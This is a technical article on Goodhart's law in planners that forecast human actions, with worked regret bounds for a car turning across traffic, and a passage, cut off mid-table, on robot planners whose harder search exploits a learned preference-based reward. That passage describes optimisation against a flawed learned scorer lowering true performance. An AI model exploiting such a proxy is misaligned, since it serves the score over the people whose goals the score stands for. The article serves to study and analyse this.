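# Goodhart's law in planners that rely on predicted human actions

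## Planning on predictions of what people will do

A self-driving car, a delivery robot or a program that plays a team game has to act before it knows what the people around it will do. Engineers commonly use a prediction model, usually learned from recordings of behaviour, to forecast what those people will do next. A separate planner then compares possible sequences of the agent's own actions and picks the one that would work best if the forecast were correct. A plan's score is therefore a stand-in for the result the agent will actually get. A plan can score highest because it is good or because the forecast is wrong in its favour, and a more thorough search finds more plans of both kinds. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the pattern in which optimising a stand-in measure harms the result it stands for.

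### The planning loop

For example, a self-driving car might be waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction without lights while one other car, driven by a human, approaches. Several times a second, the waiting car's computer repeats a cycle. Sensors measure the position and speed of both cars. The prediction model forecasts the other driver's actions over the next few seconds, such as holding his speed or braking gently. The planner draws up candidate plans, including going now, creeping forward and then going, waiting until the other car has passed, and many variants of each. It simulates each plan alongside the forecast and scores it for progress, comfort and distance from the other car. The car carries out only the first action of the best plan before the cycle restarts.

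Because the car plans repeatedly, it can correct for a wrong forecast. If the driver doesn't brake as predicted, the next cycle starts from his actual speed. But correction gets harder as the car carries out its plan, and few good plans remain once it is halfway across the oncoming lane.

Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes in some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction of the agent's next actions, its goals or its general type of behaviour. They note that some modellers assume the other agent always does the same thing after the same history, which simplifies planning but rules out the mistakes that people make. Early modellers also tended to assume that behaviour stays fixed, whereas a driver may adapt to what he sees the other car do. Albrecht and Stone write the prediction as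 P(a | H), the probability of action a after the history H. Because H ends at the present, it doesn't include the plan that the planning agent is about to choose, so a model of this form gives the same forecast whichever plan that agent picks.

### Return, value and regret

The vocabulary for scoring plans comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to act. A state describes the situation at one moment: here, the positions and speeds of the two cars. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The reward is a number attached to each step, high for progress and very low for a collision. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. The return is the discounted sum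 of all rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the value function V(s) gives the return that a policy will earn on average from state s onwards.

No computer can simulate an endless sum. The planner therefore simulates a limited number of steps, the lookahead length L, and adds a terminal value estimate, a learned guess of the return still to come. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, use a planner of this type for one automated car and one human driver. In slightly simplified notation, it maximises

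predicted return = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ^(L−1) r̂_(L−1) + γ^L V̂(x̂_L)

where x̂_L is the forecast state after L steps and the hats mark quantities that rest on a forecast or a guess. The choice of L decides how much weight each ingredient carries. With γ = 0.9, the terminal estimate has a weight of 0.59 after 5 steps and 0.12 after 20. A planner that looks further ahead leans less on the learned guess and more on the forecast of the other driver.

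This kind of planning is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent uses a model of its surroundings to simulate the results of actions before it acts. A model-free system learns from experience which actions bring high reward, without such a simulation. A model may be wrong about only some things. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume that their car's model of road physics is correct and that only its predictions about the human are uncertain.

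Regret measures how well the whole system works. It is the return of the best possible policy minus the return obtained, averaged if there are several interactions. Regret does not depend only on forecasting accuracy, as *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) illustrates with a simulated robot car and a pedestrian. The robot mispredicted the pedestrian's path in two runs, but only the second error led to high regret. In the first run, the robot expected the pedestrian to walk straight ahead and still reached its goal. In the second, it expected the pedestrian to block its goal, drove straight on and hit the pedestrian, who had also walked straight on.

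### Wrong forecasts and wrong rewards

The agent's true objective is the return it actually obtains, but the planner maximises a proxy, the predicted return. The proxy depends mainly on a forecast of what will happen and a reward function that assigns it a value, and either can be wrong.

Suppose the turning car's reward function omits the discomfort of a driver who has to brake hard. Even with a perfect forecast, the car would then choose turns that force other drivers to brake hard, because it puts the wrong value on the outcome. Now suppose instead that the reward function is sound, but the car wrongly predicts that the other driver will brake. It then chooses its turn by evaluating a future that will not occur. These two faults need different repairs. An engineer can find a wrong forecast by comparing it with what the driver did a few seconds later. That comparison won't reveal a wrong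 reward function, because events unfold as forecast and the car's score is as high as expected.

The planner ranks plans by their total scores, so a plan whose score is too high moves up the ranking whether the error is in the reward function or in the forecast of what people will do. Results about wrong reward functions, which researchers have studied more directly as a case of Goodhart's law, are therefore a useful guide to wrong forecasts, but they cannot replace evidence about the forecasts themselves.

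### Goodhart's law

The law began as a remark about monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, helped to show around 1970 that the amount of money people held had a stable statistical relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relation would let it control the money supply through interest rates alone. According to Goodhart's *Whither Now?* (1997), the Bank changed the system in 1971, the banks began to compete for deposits with more attractive rates, and the relation for the broad measure of money broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. The relation for the narrow measure, which the Bank had not made its main guide, held for the time being. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries the relation that failed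 worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure. He put this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. The law is usually worded as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

Computer scientists now use the law for a more specific claim. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a pattern in which optimising an imperfect proxy improves the true objective up to some critical point and makes it worse beyond that point. The researchers tested this for wrong reward functions in small artificial worlds such as grids, trees and randomly generated networks of states. For each world they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two to make a series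 of proxies at growing distances from it. They then raised the search strength, meaning how strongly the agent favours the top-scoring options. In one of their two methods, the agent picks an action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected return and α is a temperature. A high temperature gives nearly random behaviour, and a low one makes the agent nearly always pick the top scorer. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, so a drop is common but far from inevitable, and cannot be assumed for a given planner. These agents also had an exact model of their world, so the result does not show how often a wrong forecast produces the same curve.

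Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish the mechanisms that can cause such a collapse. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest are seldom as good as their height would suggest. In this simple model, selection still helps, but less than the proxy values indicate.

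In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a region where the relation between proxy and goal, learned from ordinary cases, no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the examples of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, and a simple curve that fits data in a narrow range but is inaccurate outside it. A driving planner has the same problem when its prediction model has learned from ordinary gaps in traffic and the search proposes a turn into a gap that no recorded driver tried. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sharp.

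Causal Goodhart can occur without extreme values because it arises from acting on the system. For example, someone who uses a model of wind speed to decide where to place windmills may find that the windmills slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when an AI system optimises against a learned score, gives a related example. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good, but making an answer longer does not make it better. In adversarial Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining variant, other agents pursue their own goals and can exploit the proxy.

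### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated how much selection alone can inflate a score in decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest. In their simplest case, applied to a planner, every plan has the same true value, say zero, and each predicted return contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. No plan's score is biased, but the planner always picks the highest score, and the highest of several scores is usually above zero.

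Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the general formula. If a single score has the density f(v) and the cumulative distribution F(v), the highest of n scores has the density n·F(v)^(n−1)·f(v). The mean of that distribution is the amount by which the planner overrates its chosen plan:

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan, in standard deviations |
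|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The overestimate grows ever more slowly. A hundred times as many plans, from 10 to 1,000, roughly doubles it.

The effect does not require a normal distribution or equally good plans. Call the plan with the highest score A and the plan with the highest true value B. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate (its score minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero, because which plan is B does not depend on the scores. On average, therefore, the chosen plan is not underrated, however good the individual estimates are.

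When the plans' true values differ, the best plan often wins on merit and the overestimate shrinks, though more slowly than the original article reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an overestimate of 0.54 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, where the article had 0.22. Shared errors also reduce the overestimate. If a planner scores 1,000 turns against a single forecast of the oncoming car, its errors are not independent, because a forecast speed that is too low makes every plan that goes first look better. The figure of 3.24 describes a textbook case, so the overestimate in robots needs to be measured separately.

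A planner can also overrate a plan without choosing badly. If all plans are worth the same, the best-scoring of 1,000 will probably fall short of its score, but it will be no worse than the others. Searching does harm only when the errors in the scores favour worse plans, which can happen even if the errors average zero for every plan. Suppose that cautious plans are worth 0 and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while assertive plans are worth −1 and, because they depend more on the other driver, have errors with a standard deviation of 2. A planner that compares one plan of each sort picks the assertive one about 31 per cent of the time, for an average real value of −0.31. With 1,000 of each, the best assertive score averages about 5.5 and the best cautious score about 1.6. The planner then picks an assertive plan almost every time, and the average real value falls to about −1.

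El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make a similar distinction in general terms. Over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal under the weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful under the strong form. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. Long tails, in which very large errors are not very rare, favour the strong form.

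Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that treats each score as a noisy measurement and moves it towards what one expected beforehand, with noisier scores moved further. In the example above, this would lower the assertive scores most and restore the cautious choice. *Embedded Agency* regards the regressional variant as the easiest to overcome, also by this method. Ben-Haim objects that, in practice, someone has to supply the probability distributions. A planner's designers seldom know how wrong their forecasts are for the unusual plans that a strong search finds, which is where the correction would matter most.

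### Accumulated, selected and intervention error

A forecast of human behaviour can mislead a planner in three ways.

Accumulated error grows with each simulated step, and it affects a plan chosen at random as much as one the planner selects. If the model underestimates the oncoming car's speed by 1 metre per second, its forecast of the car's position is off by 1 metre after one second and by 6 metres after six.

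The error in the chosen plan is large because the search favors plans whose returns the model overestimates. Among 1,000 ways of making the left turn, there may be a few where a quirk of training leads the model to predict that the other driver will brake unusually early. Those plans score well, so the car is likely to follow one of them, even if the model is accurate for the rest. Regressional and extremal Goodhart both work this way.

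Intervention error corresponds to the causal variant of Goodhart's law. It arises when people respond to the agent's action differently than the correlation in the data suggests. For example, drivers in a set of recordings may have turned in front of oncoming cars only after those cars had begun to slow. The recordings would then show that oncoming drivers nearly always slow down when someone turns in front of them. A car that assumes turning causes them to slow will pull out in front of a driver who has no intention of braking. More recordings of the same kind would not correct this error, because they would show the same pattern.

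The three kinds of error require different tests. Comparing forecasts with events at increasing distances in time reveals accumulated error, provided the plans were not chosen by a search. Selected error appears as a gap between the error in the chosen plan and the average error over all candidates, and the gap should widen when the planner compares more plans at the same lookahead length. An open-loop test can miss intervention error entirely, because the planner runs against a fixed recording in which the other driver does the same thing whatever the car does. Detecting it requires a closed-loop test, in which each action changes what happens next.

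It is often unclear why a planner does worse with a longer lookahead. Errors have more time to build up, and the planner has more plans to choose from. With five possible actions per step, there are 3,125 plans of 5 steps and nearly 10 million of 10 steps. Wang and colleagues treat a longer lookahead as stronger optimisation of a proxy and explain the resulting loss by Goodhart's law, but accumulated error alone could produce the same pattern of loss.

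## A self-driving car and one human driver: a regret bound for planning length

Wang and colleagues presented their analysis at the Conference on Parsimony and Learning in March 2025, and their abstract lists Goodhart's law among the findings. Their evidence is mathematical. They derive an upper bound on the car's regret, which the regret cannot exceed if the assumptions hold, and examine how this bound changes with the lookahead length L. For some parameter values, the bound first falls and then rises as L increases. A rising bound means a weaker guarantee, but not necessarily worse driving, because the actual regret may be far below the bound.

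### The game and its two players

The car and the human driver play a stochastic game, in which their actions together determine both players' rewards and the next state. At each step, the car picks an action u_A, such as an acceleration, and the driver picks an action u_H. They have separate reward functions, so they are neither a team nor strict opponents.

The driver is short-sighted and imprecise. In the analysis he considers only his immediate reward, and he misses his best action u*_H by a random error:

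u_H = u*_H + ε_H, with ε_H ~ N(μ_H, Σ_H)

N(μ, Σ) denotes a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The mean μ_H is the driver's consistent error, such as braking too late or too gently, and is zero for a driver who is only erratic.

The car has its own error to deal with, because it can only predict what the driver will do:

û_H = u_H + ε_A, with ε_A ~ N(μ_A, σ_A² I)

Here μ_A is the prediction model's bias and σ_A is the spread of its errors. The identity matrix I means that the errors in the d components of the action, such as steering or braking, are independent and have the same spread.

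The bound is limited in two ways. It assumes that the prediction error comes from the same distribution whatever the car does, and it measures the car's regret against the best policy for the same sequence of driver actions. The regret therefore ignores the possibility that the driver would have braked for a different plan, although drivers on real roads do respond to a car's plan.

### How a small misprediction grows

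Wang and colleagues start with a linear system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the two actions:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B_A u_A(t) + B_H u_H(t)

The car's simulation uses the same equation but puts the predicted action û_H in place of u_H. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the forecast error y after l simulated steps:

y(l) = A y(l−1) + B_H ε_A

The simulation starts from the measured state, so y(0) = 0. After one step the error is B_H ε₁, and after two it is A B_H ε₁ + B_H ε₂. Each misprediction enters through B_H, and every later step multiplies it by A.

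How fast the error grows depends on A. Suppose the state and action are single numbers, B_H is 1, and the model has a constant bias of 0.1 with no scatter. If A = 1, each error persists unchanged and the forecast is off by 1.0 after ten steps. If A = 0.5, old errors fade and the total error levels off near 0.2. If A = 1.2, old errors grow and the total reaches 2.6 after ten steps.

The car's own action does not appear in the equation for y because it enters the real and simulated systems identically and cancels. In the linear case, the forecast state is therefore off by the same amount for every plan the car might compare.

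For the general case Wang and colleagues model the forecast error as a diffusion process, a random path with a steady drift. They let both drift and variance grow in proportion to time, so step i adds a bias of iμ_A and a variance of iσ_A². Since 1 + 2 + … + l = l(l+1)/2, the average squared error after l steps is

E(l) = (l(l+1)/2)² ‖μ_A‖² + σ_A² d · l(l+1)/2

and √E(l) is a typical size for the error. For large l, the bias contributes roughly l²/2 and the scatter roughly l/√2.

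The factor l(l+1)/2 in the bias part has a simple physical interpretation. If the car misjudges the driver's acceleration by a constant amount, the error in speed grows with each step, and the error in position is the sum of those speed errors. The scatter part fits this interpretation less well, because independent errors in acceleration would give the position a variance of 30σ_A² after four steps, while the formula has 10σ_A².

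### The bound for one interaction

The main result about lookahead length is Lemma 4.4. It bounds the performance gap, which is the regret in a single interaction:

gap ≤ γ^L μ_v + Σ_{l=1..L} (V_max + l R_max) γ^l √E(l)

In the first term, μ_v is the average error of the terminal value estimate, which is the true optimal value minus the estimated one. The discount factor γ shrinks this error's contribution with every extra step. The sum covers mispredictions of the driver. At each simulated step, it multiplies the typical forecast error √E(l) by the amount at stake, made up of the highest possible value V_max and l rewards of at most R_max each. All the terms in the sum are positive, so a longer lookahead always increases it.

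Going from L−1 to L steps saves (γ^(L−1) − γ^L)μ_v in the first term and adds one new term to the sum. Dividing both by γ^L shows that the extra step lowers the bound exactly when

(1−γ)μ_v/γ > (V_max + L R_max) √E(L)

Because the left side is the same for every L and the right side grows with L, the bound has a single lowest point, at the largest L that meets the condition.

Take γ = 0.85, μ_v = V_max = 10, R_max = 1 and d = 1, with a small bias μ_A = 0.02 and a small scatter σ_A = 0.05. The left side is then 1.76. The right side is 0.59 for the first step, 1.26 for the second and 2.23 for the third, so two steps are best:

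| Lookahead length L | Value-estimate term | Misprediction term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 8.50 | 0.50 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 7.22 | 1.42 | 8.64 |
| 3 | 6.14 | 2.79 | 8.93 |
| 4 | 5.22 | 4.65 | 9.87 |

The numbers illustrate little beyond the shape of the curve. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1−0.85) = 6.67, so regret would be below the bound of 8.64 under any plan.

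The best planning length depends on the accuracy of the value estimate and of the predictions. Halving the value error μ_v to 5 makes one step best, while halving the bias and scatter of the predictions makes three steps best. With γ raised to 0.95 and everything else as before, the bound is lowest with no lookahead at all, because one simulated step then reduces the weight of the value estimate by only 5 per cent, too little to offset the misprediction it adds. By this formula, a car should simulate fewer steps when its discount factor gives more weight to the distant future.

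### Repeated interactions and the driver's mistakes

A car that meets drivers again and again can improve its value estimate as it goes. Theorem 4.6 bounds the average regret over T interactions:

R_A(T) ≤ Σ_{l=1..L} (V_max + l R_max) γ^l √E(l) + (γ^L/T) [Γμ_v + Λ(s M σ_A² + (s + λ)‖μ_A‖²)]

The first part is the misprediction term from the lemma. In the second part, μ_v is the initial value error. The factor Γ is the sum of γ^(L+1), γ^(2(L+1)) and so on, with one term for each interaction, because each update shrinks the initial error by a factor of γ^(L+1). The remaining expression covers errors that mispredictions introduce into the value estimate during the updates. It contains the size M of the action space, the largest weight s in the reward functions, a constant λ that depends on the largest possible action, and another sum Λ of powers of γ.

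In the worked example with two steps of lookahead, the initial value error adds 4.4 to the bound for one interaction, 1.1 to the average over ten and 0.1 to the average over a hundred, while the misprediction term stays at 1.42. As the number of interactions T grows, only the misprediction term remains, and it is smallest for the shortest lookahead. Two steps is therefore the best length for a car with a poor value estimate, but for an experienced car the bound is lowest with no lookahead.

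That conclusion rests on a doubtful step. Suppose each update multiplies the old error in the value estimate by γ^(L+1) and adds an error δ from new mispredictions. The total error then approaches δ/(1−γ^(L+1)), and averaging over more interactions does not remove it. The theorem seems to omit this lasting error, because Λ stays finite however large T becomes and its contribution vanishes when divided by T.

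For the driver, Wang and colleagues derive a separate bound (Theorem 4.7):

R_H(T) ≤ s M σ_H² + (s + λ_H)‖μ_H‖²

It depends only on the driver's errors, and more interactions do not lower it because he doesn't learn. It follows from the assumption that his reward is f_H(x, u_A) + u_Hᵀ S_H u_H, where the first term depends on the state and the car's action, and the second is quadratic in his own action.

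With this form of reward, the car's action changes how much reward the driver gets but not which of his actions is best. A driver who considers only his immediate reward would therefore choose the same action whatever the car did, so the model leaves out the mutual adjustment that makes driving among people difficult.

The bound also seems to be missing a factor of 2. Suppose that the driver's action is a single number between −1 and 1, his reward is its square, and his best action u* is 1. If he always falls short by 0.1, his reward is 0.81, a loss of 0.19, but the formula gives a maximum loss of 0.11. An error ε changes the squared action by 2u*ε + ε², and the constant λ_H accounts for only half of the 2u*ε term.

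Corollary 5.1 combines the two players. It compares what happens with the outcome when both act optimally, and it splits the difference into the harm each does to themselves and to the other. In the resulting bound the car's typical forecast error counts twice at every simulated step, and a matching term for the driver's mistakes counts once:

R_joint(T) ≤ Σ_{l=1..L} (V_max + l R_max) γ^l (2√E(l) + √E_H(l)) + s M σ_H² + (s + λ_H)‖μ_H‖² + (γ^L/T) Ψ

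E_H(l) is E(l) with the driver's μ_H and σ_H, and Ψ is the square bracket from Theorem 4.6. The driver's mistakes now add more to the bound when the car looks further ahead. But √E_H(l) should also cover the loss that his mistakes would cause even to a perfect car, and that loss cannot depend on how many steps a real car simulates.

### Recalculating the published claims

Wang and colleagues plot the bound of Lemma 4.4 for five sets of parameters. They report that a longer lookahead helps up to a critical point and then hurts, which they take as a clear demonstration of Goodhart's law. The formula does not reproduce the initial improvement, because in all five settings the bound rises from L = 1 onwards. Their first setting has a bias of 0.8 and a scatter of 1, which are 40 and 20 times the values in the worked example. With the other quantities as in that example, the bound is 20.5 for one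 step, 44.9 for two, 86.8 for three and about 940 for ten. The first step would lower the bound only if the typical one-step error √E(1) were below 0.16, and in this setting it is 1.28.

These figures also conflict with the claim that the bounds are tight. A bound is tight if the actual regret can reach or approach it. If returns are never negative, the regret cannot exceed V_max, which is 10 here, so it cannot come near 20.5 or 940.

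Another problem is that μ_v is an average in which errors of opposite sign cancel. Suppose that the car predicts the driver perfectly but overestimates the value of every state by 3. The constant error does not change the ranking of plans, so the car acts optimally and its gap is zero. But μ_v is −3, so the formula gives an upper bound of −3γ^L, which is impossible because it is less than the actual gap. Now suppose that the estimate is 3 too high in half the states and 3 too low in the rest. The average error and the bound are then both zero, but the planner will steer towards the overrated states and may do worse than optimal as a result.

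The source of the trouble becomes visible when one splits the gap into two differences:

gap = (optimal value − predicted value of the chosen plan) + (predicted value of the chosen plan − value obtained)

The chosen plan has the highest score, so its predicted value is at least that of the truly optimal plan. The first difference is therefore no larger than the amount by which the planner underrates the optimal plan, which leads to terms like those in the lemma, including the average μ_v. The second difference is the amount by which the planner overrates the plan it chose, and Lemma 4.4 has no separate term for it. The lemma follows if one treats the chosen plan's predicted value as the value the car obtains, but Goodhart's law concerns the difference between the two.

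The formula also depends on the units of measurement. Expressing the driver's actions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies μ_A, σ_A and the whole misprediction term by 100, while the car's actual regret stays the same. To avoid this, the lemma would need a bound on how much the return can change per unit of error in the state. That change can be very large near a collision, where a few centimetres may separate a narrow pass from a crash.

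Wang and colleagues use their joint bound to advise engineers on what to improve. They report that lowering μ_A from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts the regret from 4,000 to 1,800, which they call a 30 per cent reduction, though it is 55 per cent. Halving the initial value error lowers the regret only from 51.41 to 51.38, and they conclude that better prediction models bring much greater benefits. However, the two comparisons start from regrets of about 4,000 and about 51, so they involve very different cars. The ranking is reversed in the worked example for one interaction, where halving the value error lowers the best available bound from 8.64 to 4.75 and halving the prediction errors lowers it only to 7.53.

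### An earlier bound with a different shape

Robotics researchers had already analysed planners that combine a limited lookahead with a terminal value estimate. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, derived a bound for a single agent whose model of its surroundings is imperfect. Writing H for the lookahead length, they show that

J* − J ≤ 2/(1−γ^H) · [C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v]

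C = R_max Σ_{t=0..H−1} γ^t t ε_m + γ^H H ε_m V_max

where J* is the best possible return and J the return obtained. The error ε_v is the largest error of the value estimate in any state, so errors of opposite sign cannot cancel. The model error ε_m is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system assign to any event. It lies between 0 and 1 and has no units. The quantity ε_p measures how far the search falls short of the top-scoring plan.

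The proof compares the best plan's return in the model with its real return, then does the same for the chosen plan. Each difference is at most C, which gives the factor of 2. The bound holds for the chosen plan because ε_m limits the model's error for every state and action, so the search cannot find a plan whose difference exceeds C, however many plans it compares. A better search only improves the guarantee, by reducing ε_p.

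At first sight this bound contains the same trade-off, because C grows with H. But no return can exceed R_max/(1−γ) when rewards lie between 0 and R_max. If one uses that figure for V_max, the sum simplifies to

C = γ R_max ε_m (1−γ^H)/(1−γ)²

and the factor (1−γ^H) cancels against the one in front of the bracket. The contribution of the model error is then 2γR_max ε_m/(1−γ)² for every lookahead length. With γ = 0.85, R_max = 1, ε_m = 0.01, ε_v = 1 and a perfect search, it is always 0.76. The value error contributes 11.33 for one step, 3.18 for three and 0.49 for ten, so the total falls from 12.09 to 3.94 and then to 1.25. It never turns upwards.

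In the proof by Sikchi and colleagues, the agent carries out all H steps before it plans again. A longer plan accumulates more error, but the agent needs fewer plans, and the two effects balance. Lemma 4.4 instead covers one interaction, lets the error of each step grow with its distance, and allows a loss of up to V_max at every step rather than only at the last. The part of its bound that rises with planning length comes from these assumptions, not from lookahead itself.

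Other bounds fall in between. In *Look Before Leap* (2025), lookahead helps when the error of the value estimate exceeds a measure of the model's uncertainty, a condition close to that of Wang and colleagues. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives an error in predicted return that can grow with the square of the planning horizon, but it does not consider human drivers or a search among plans.

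A single error limit for all states and actions is hard to meet with a model learned from recordings. Sikchi and colleagues therefore add a version of the bound in which ε_m applies only to the data, with extra terms for how far the planner's actions and the states it visits differ from those in the data. These terms grow when the search leads the car into unfamiliar situations.

### Two readings of "Goodhart's law"

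Wang and colleagues reasonably treat a longer lookahead as stronger optimisation of a proxy, since a car that simulates more steps has many more plans to choose from. With suitable parameters, the bound also behaves as expected, improving up to a critical point and worsening beyond it.

But increasing L changes the proxy as well as putting more pressure on it. The new proxy depends less on the value estimate and more on the forecast of the driver's actions. Karwowski and colleagues, by contrast, kept the proxy reward fixed while they increased the search strength. A curve that falls and then rises can appear whenever one source of error replaces another, even if the optimisation pressure doesn't increase.

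The bound also doesn't depend on how many plans the car compares. For a given L, it is the same for ten plans as for ten million. Because the prediction error has the same distribution whatever the car does, the forecast is just as wrong for a plan an engineer fixed in advance as for one a search selected. By the definitions used here, Lemma 4.4 describes accumulated error. Other planners have bounds that include the effect of selection. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies how sampling-based planners exploit rewards learned from human preferences.

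Such a car is still vulnerable to selected error, because even if every plan shares the same error in the forecast state, plans can gain or lose different amounts from it. If the car predicts that the driver will be slower than he is, plans that pull out in front of him gain far more from the error than plans that wait, so the search favours pulling out. This effect is part of the second difference in the gap, for which the lemma has no term. Varying L, as Wang and colleagues do, cannot isolate it.

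### Choosing the lookahead length

Wang and colleagues recommend adjusting L, for example by a grid search, which means trying a range of values and keeping the one that performs best. This advice doesn't depend on the details of the bound, only on some intermediate length working better than very short and very long ones. Experiments with learned planners give it some support, though none of those that follow involves a human driver.

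*HaM-World* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison. It trained models for four simulated control tasks and then changed only the planning horizon. The planner used the cross-entropy method, which draws many random action sequences, keeps the best and draws new ones near them. On all four tasks the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the planner still did better on one task (balancing a pole on a cart) than at the standard setting of 6, but returns on the other three fell by between 8.8 and 85.8 per cent. The paper attributes the loss to compounding prediction error. The number of sampled plans was fixed, so the loss cannot be due to sampling more plans. It could be due to a thinner search, because the same number of samples covers a much larger space of plans at 20 steps.

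Sikchi and colleagues also ended up with short lookaheads, even though their bound doesn't penalise long ones. They tested lookaheads of 2, 4 and 10 steps on simulated walking and hopping robots that learned from fixed data, using twelve datasets and two learning algorithms. The best setting used 2 steps in 14 of the 24 cases, 4 steps in 9 and 10 steps in 1. They tuned other settings at the same time, so these results don't isolate the effect of lookahead length.

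Looking further ahead can also help a great deal. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests models that simulate the future in a compressed internal representation. On four tasks with jointed objects such as drawers, the models ranked an expert's action sequence against 100 random ones, with the goal 20 steps away. With 5 simulated steps, the expert's sequence ranked on average around the 33rd or 37th percentile, depending on the model, where 0 is the top. With 10 steps it ranked near the 16th, and with 20 steps it came first every time. On the drawer-closing task, the 5-step simulation ranked it below most of the random sequences. The test used no terminal value estimate to cover the remaining steps, and the candidates were random, not chosen by a search that could have favored sequences that the model misjudged. Under those conditions, stopping too early did more damage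 than the errors that built up over 20 steps.

A more accurate model doesn't always allow a longer lookahead. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a model for a simple navigation task, with one-step prediction errors that differ by a factor of seven. At the short horizon the more accurate versions planned better, but at the long horizon the two most accurate did worse than random actions. The researchers suggest that a more accurate model produces sharper differences between the scores of possible actions, which leads the planner to commit to extreme ones. But the versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, and three versions are too few to tell which difference explains the result. In Lemma 4.4 a smaller prediction error always lowers the bound, so no one could have predicted this result from the lemma.

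With a short lookahead, the car at the junction relies more on its terminal value estimate. If the left turn takes four seconds and the car simulates one, the estimate has to cover the other three, including whether the oncoming driver will let the car finish. Sikchi and colleagues tested planners on a simulated model car that had to drift around a circle. Those with a limited lookahead and no value estimate failed to learn to drift, while the planner with a value estimate succeeded. In traffic, learning such an estimate means learning what drivers tend to do next, so errors about people can still affect the plan through the value estimate after the engineer shortens the forecast. A shorter lookahead also does not help when the first predicted action is already wrong because the driver reacts to the car's move in a way the model did not predict.

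## Robot planners that search harder: how much error a search picks out

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Soovadeep Bakshi and Apurba Bose kept the lookahead length fixed and changed only the search strength, to isolate the error that a search picks out. They measured the true return of simulated robots at each setting. The robots act alone, and the error is in a learned reward function rather than a forecast of human behaviour. In the main experiments, the planner simulates its plans with the exact physics of the test environment, so the reward is the only thing that can be wrong over the steps it simulates.

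### How the planner samples and weighs plans

The planner uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a sampling method that *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) applied to autonomous driving. At every step of an episode it goes through the same cycle:

1. A cloned policy, trained to imitate recorded behaviour, supplies a plan of 20 actions from the current state.
2. The planner adds random noise to this plan 256 times, which gives 256 proposals.
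3. It simulates each proposal and adds up the learned reward over the 20 steps. The total is the proposal's score Ĵ.
4. It gives each proposal a weight proportional to exp(Ĵ/λ), where λ is the temperature.
5. It averages the proposals using these weights, and the robot carries out the first action of the average.

At λ = 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, a proposal that scores one point more than another gets 1.4 times its weight. At λ = 0.01, their hard search, practically all the weight goes to the better-scoring proposal, so the planner in effect picks the highest-scoring of the 256 proposals. If λ is very high, all weights are equal and the robot follows the plain average of the noisy proposals. In the main tests this earned 5 to 43 per cent less than the cloned policy, because noise usually makes a good plan worse and averaging doesn't fully undo that.

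The learned reward, or scorer, is a small neural network trained on comparisons. A labeller watches two short clips of robot behaviour and picks the better one, and training adjusts the network so that the preferred clip tends to get the higher total reward. For two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, crowd workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips per robot and agreed with the true ranking on 73 and 64 per cent of them, respectively. For a robot arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate, a simulated labeller with deliberate noise agreed with the true ranking on 86 to 88 per cent of pairs. Bakshi and Bose also labelled some arm clips themselves, without knowing the true returns. On the first 300 drawer pairs, the labeller called 18 per cent ties and matched the true ranking on 97.6 per cent of the rest.

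### What harder search did to the true return

The table gives average true returns and, for the arm, successful runs in brackets. The entries for the learned scorer average 20 runs, spread over five separately trained scorers. The perfect scorer's entries for HalfCheetah and Hopper also average 20 runs, and all other entries average 10.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
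|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
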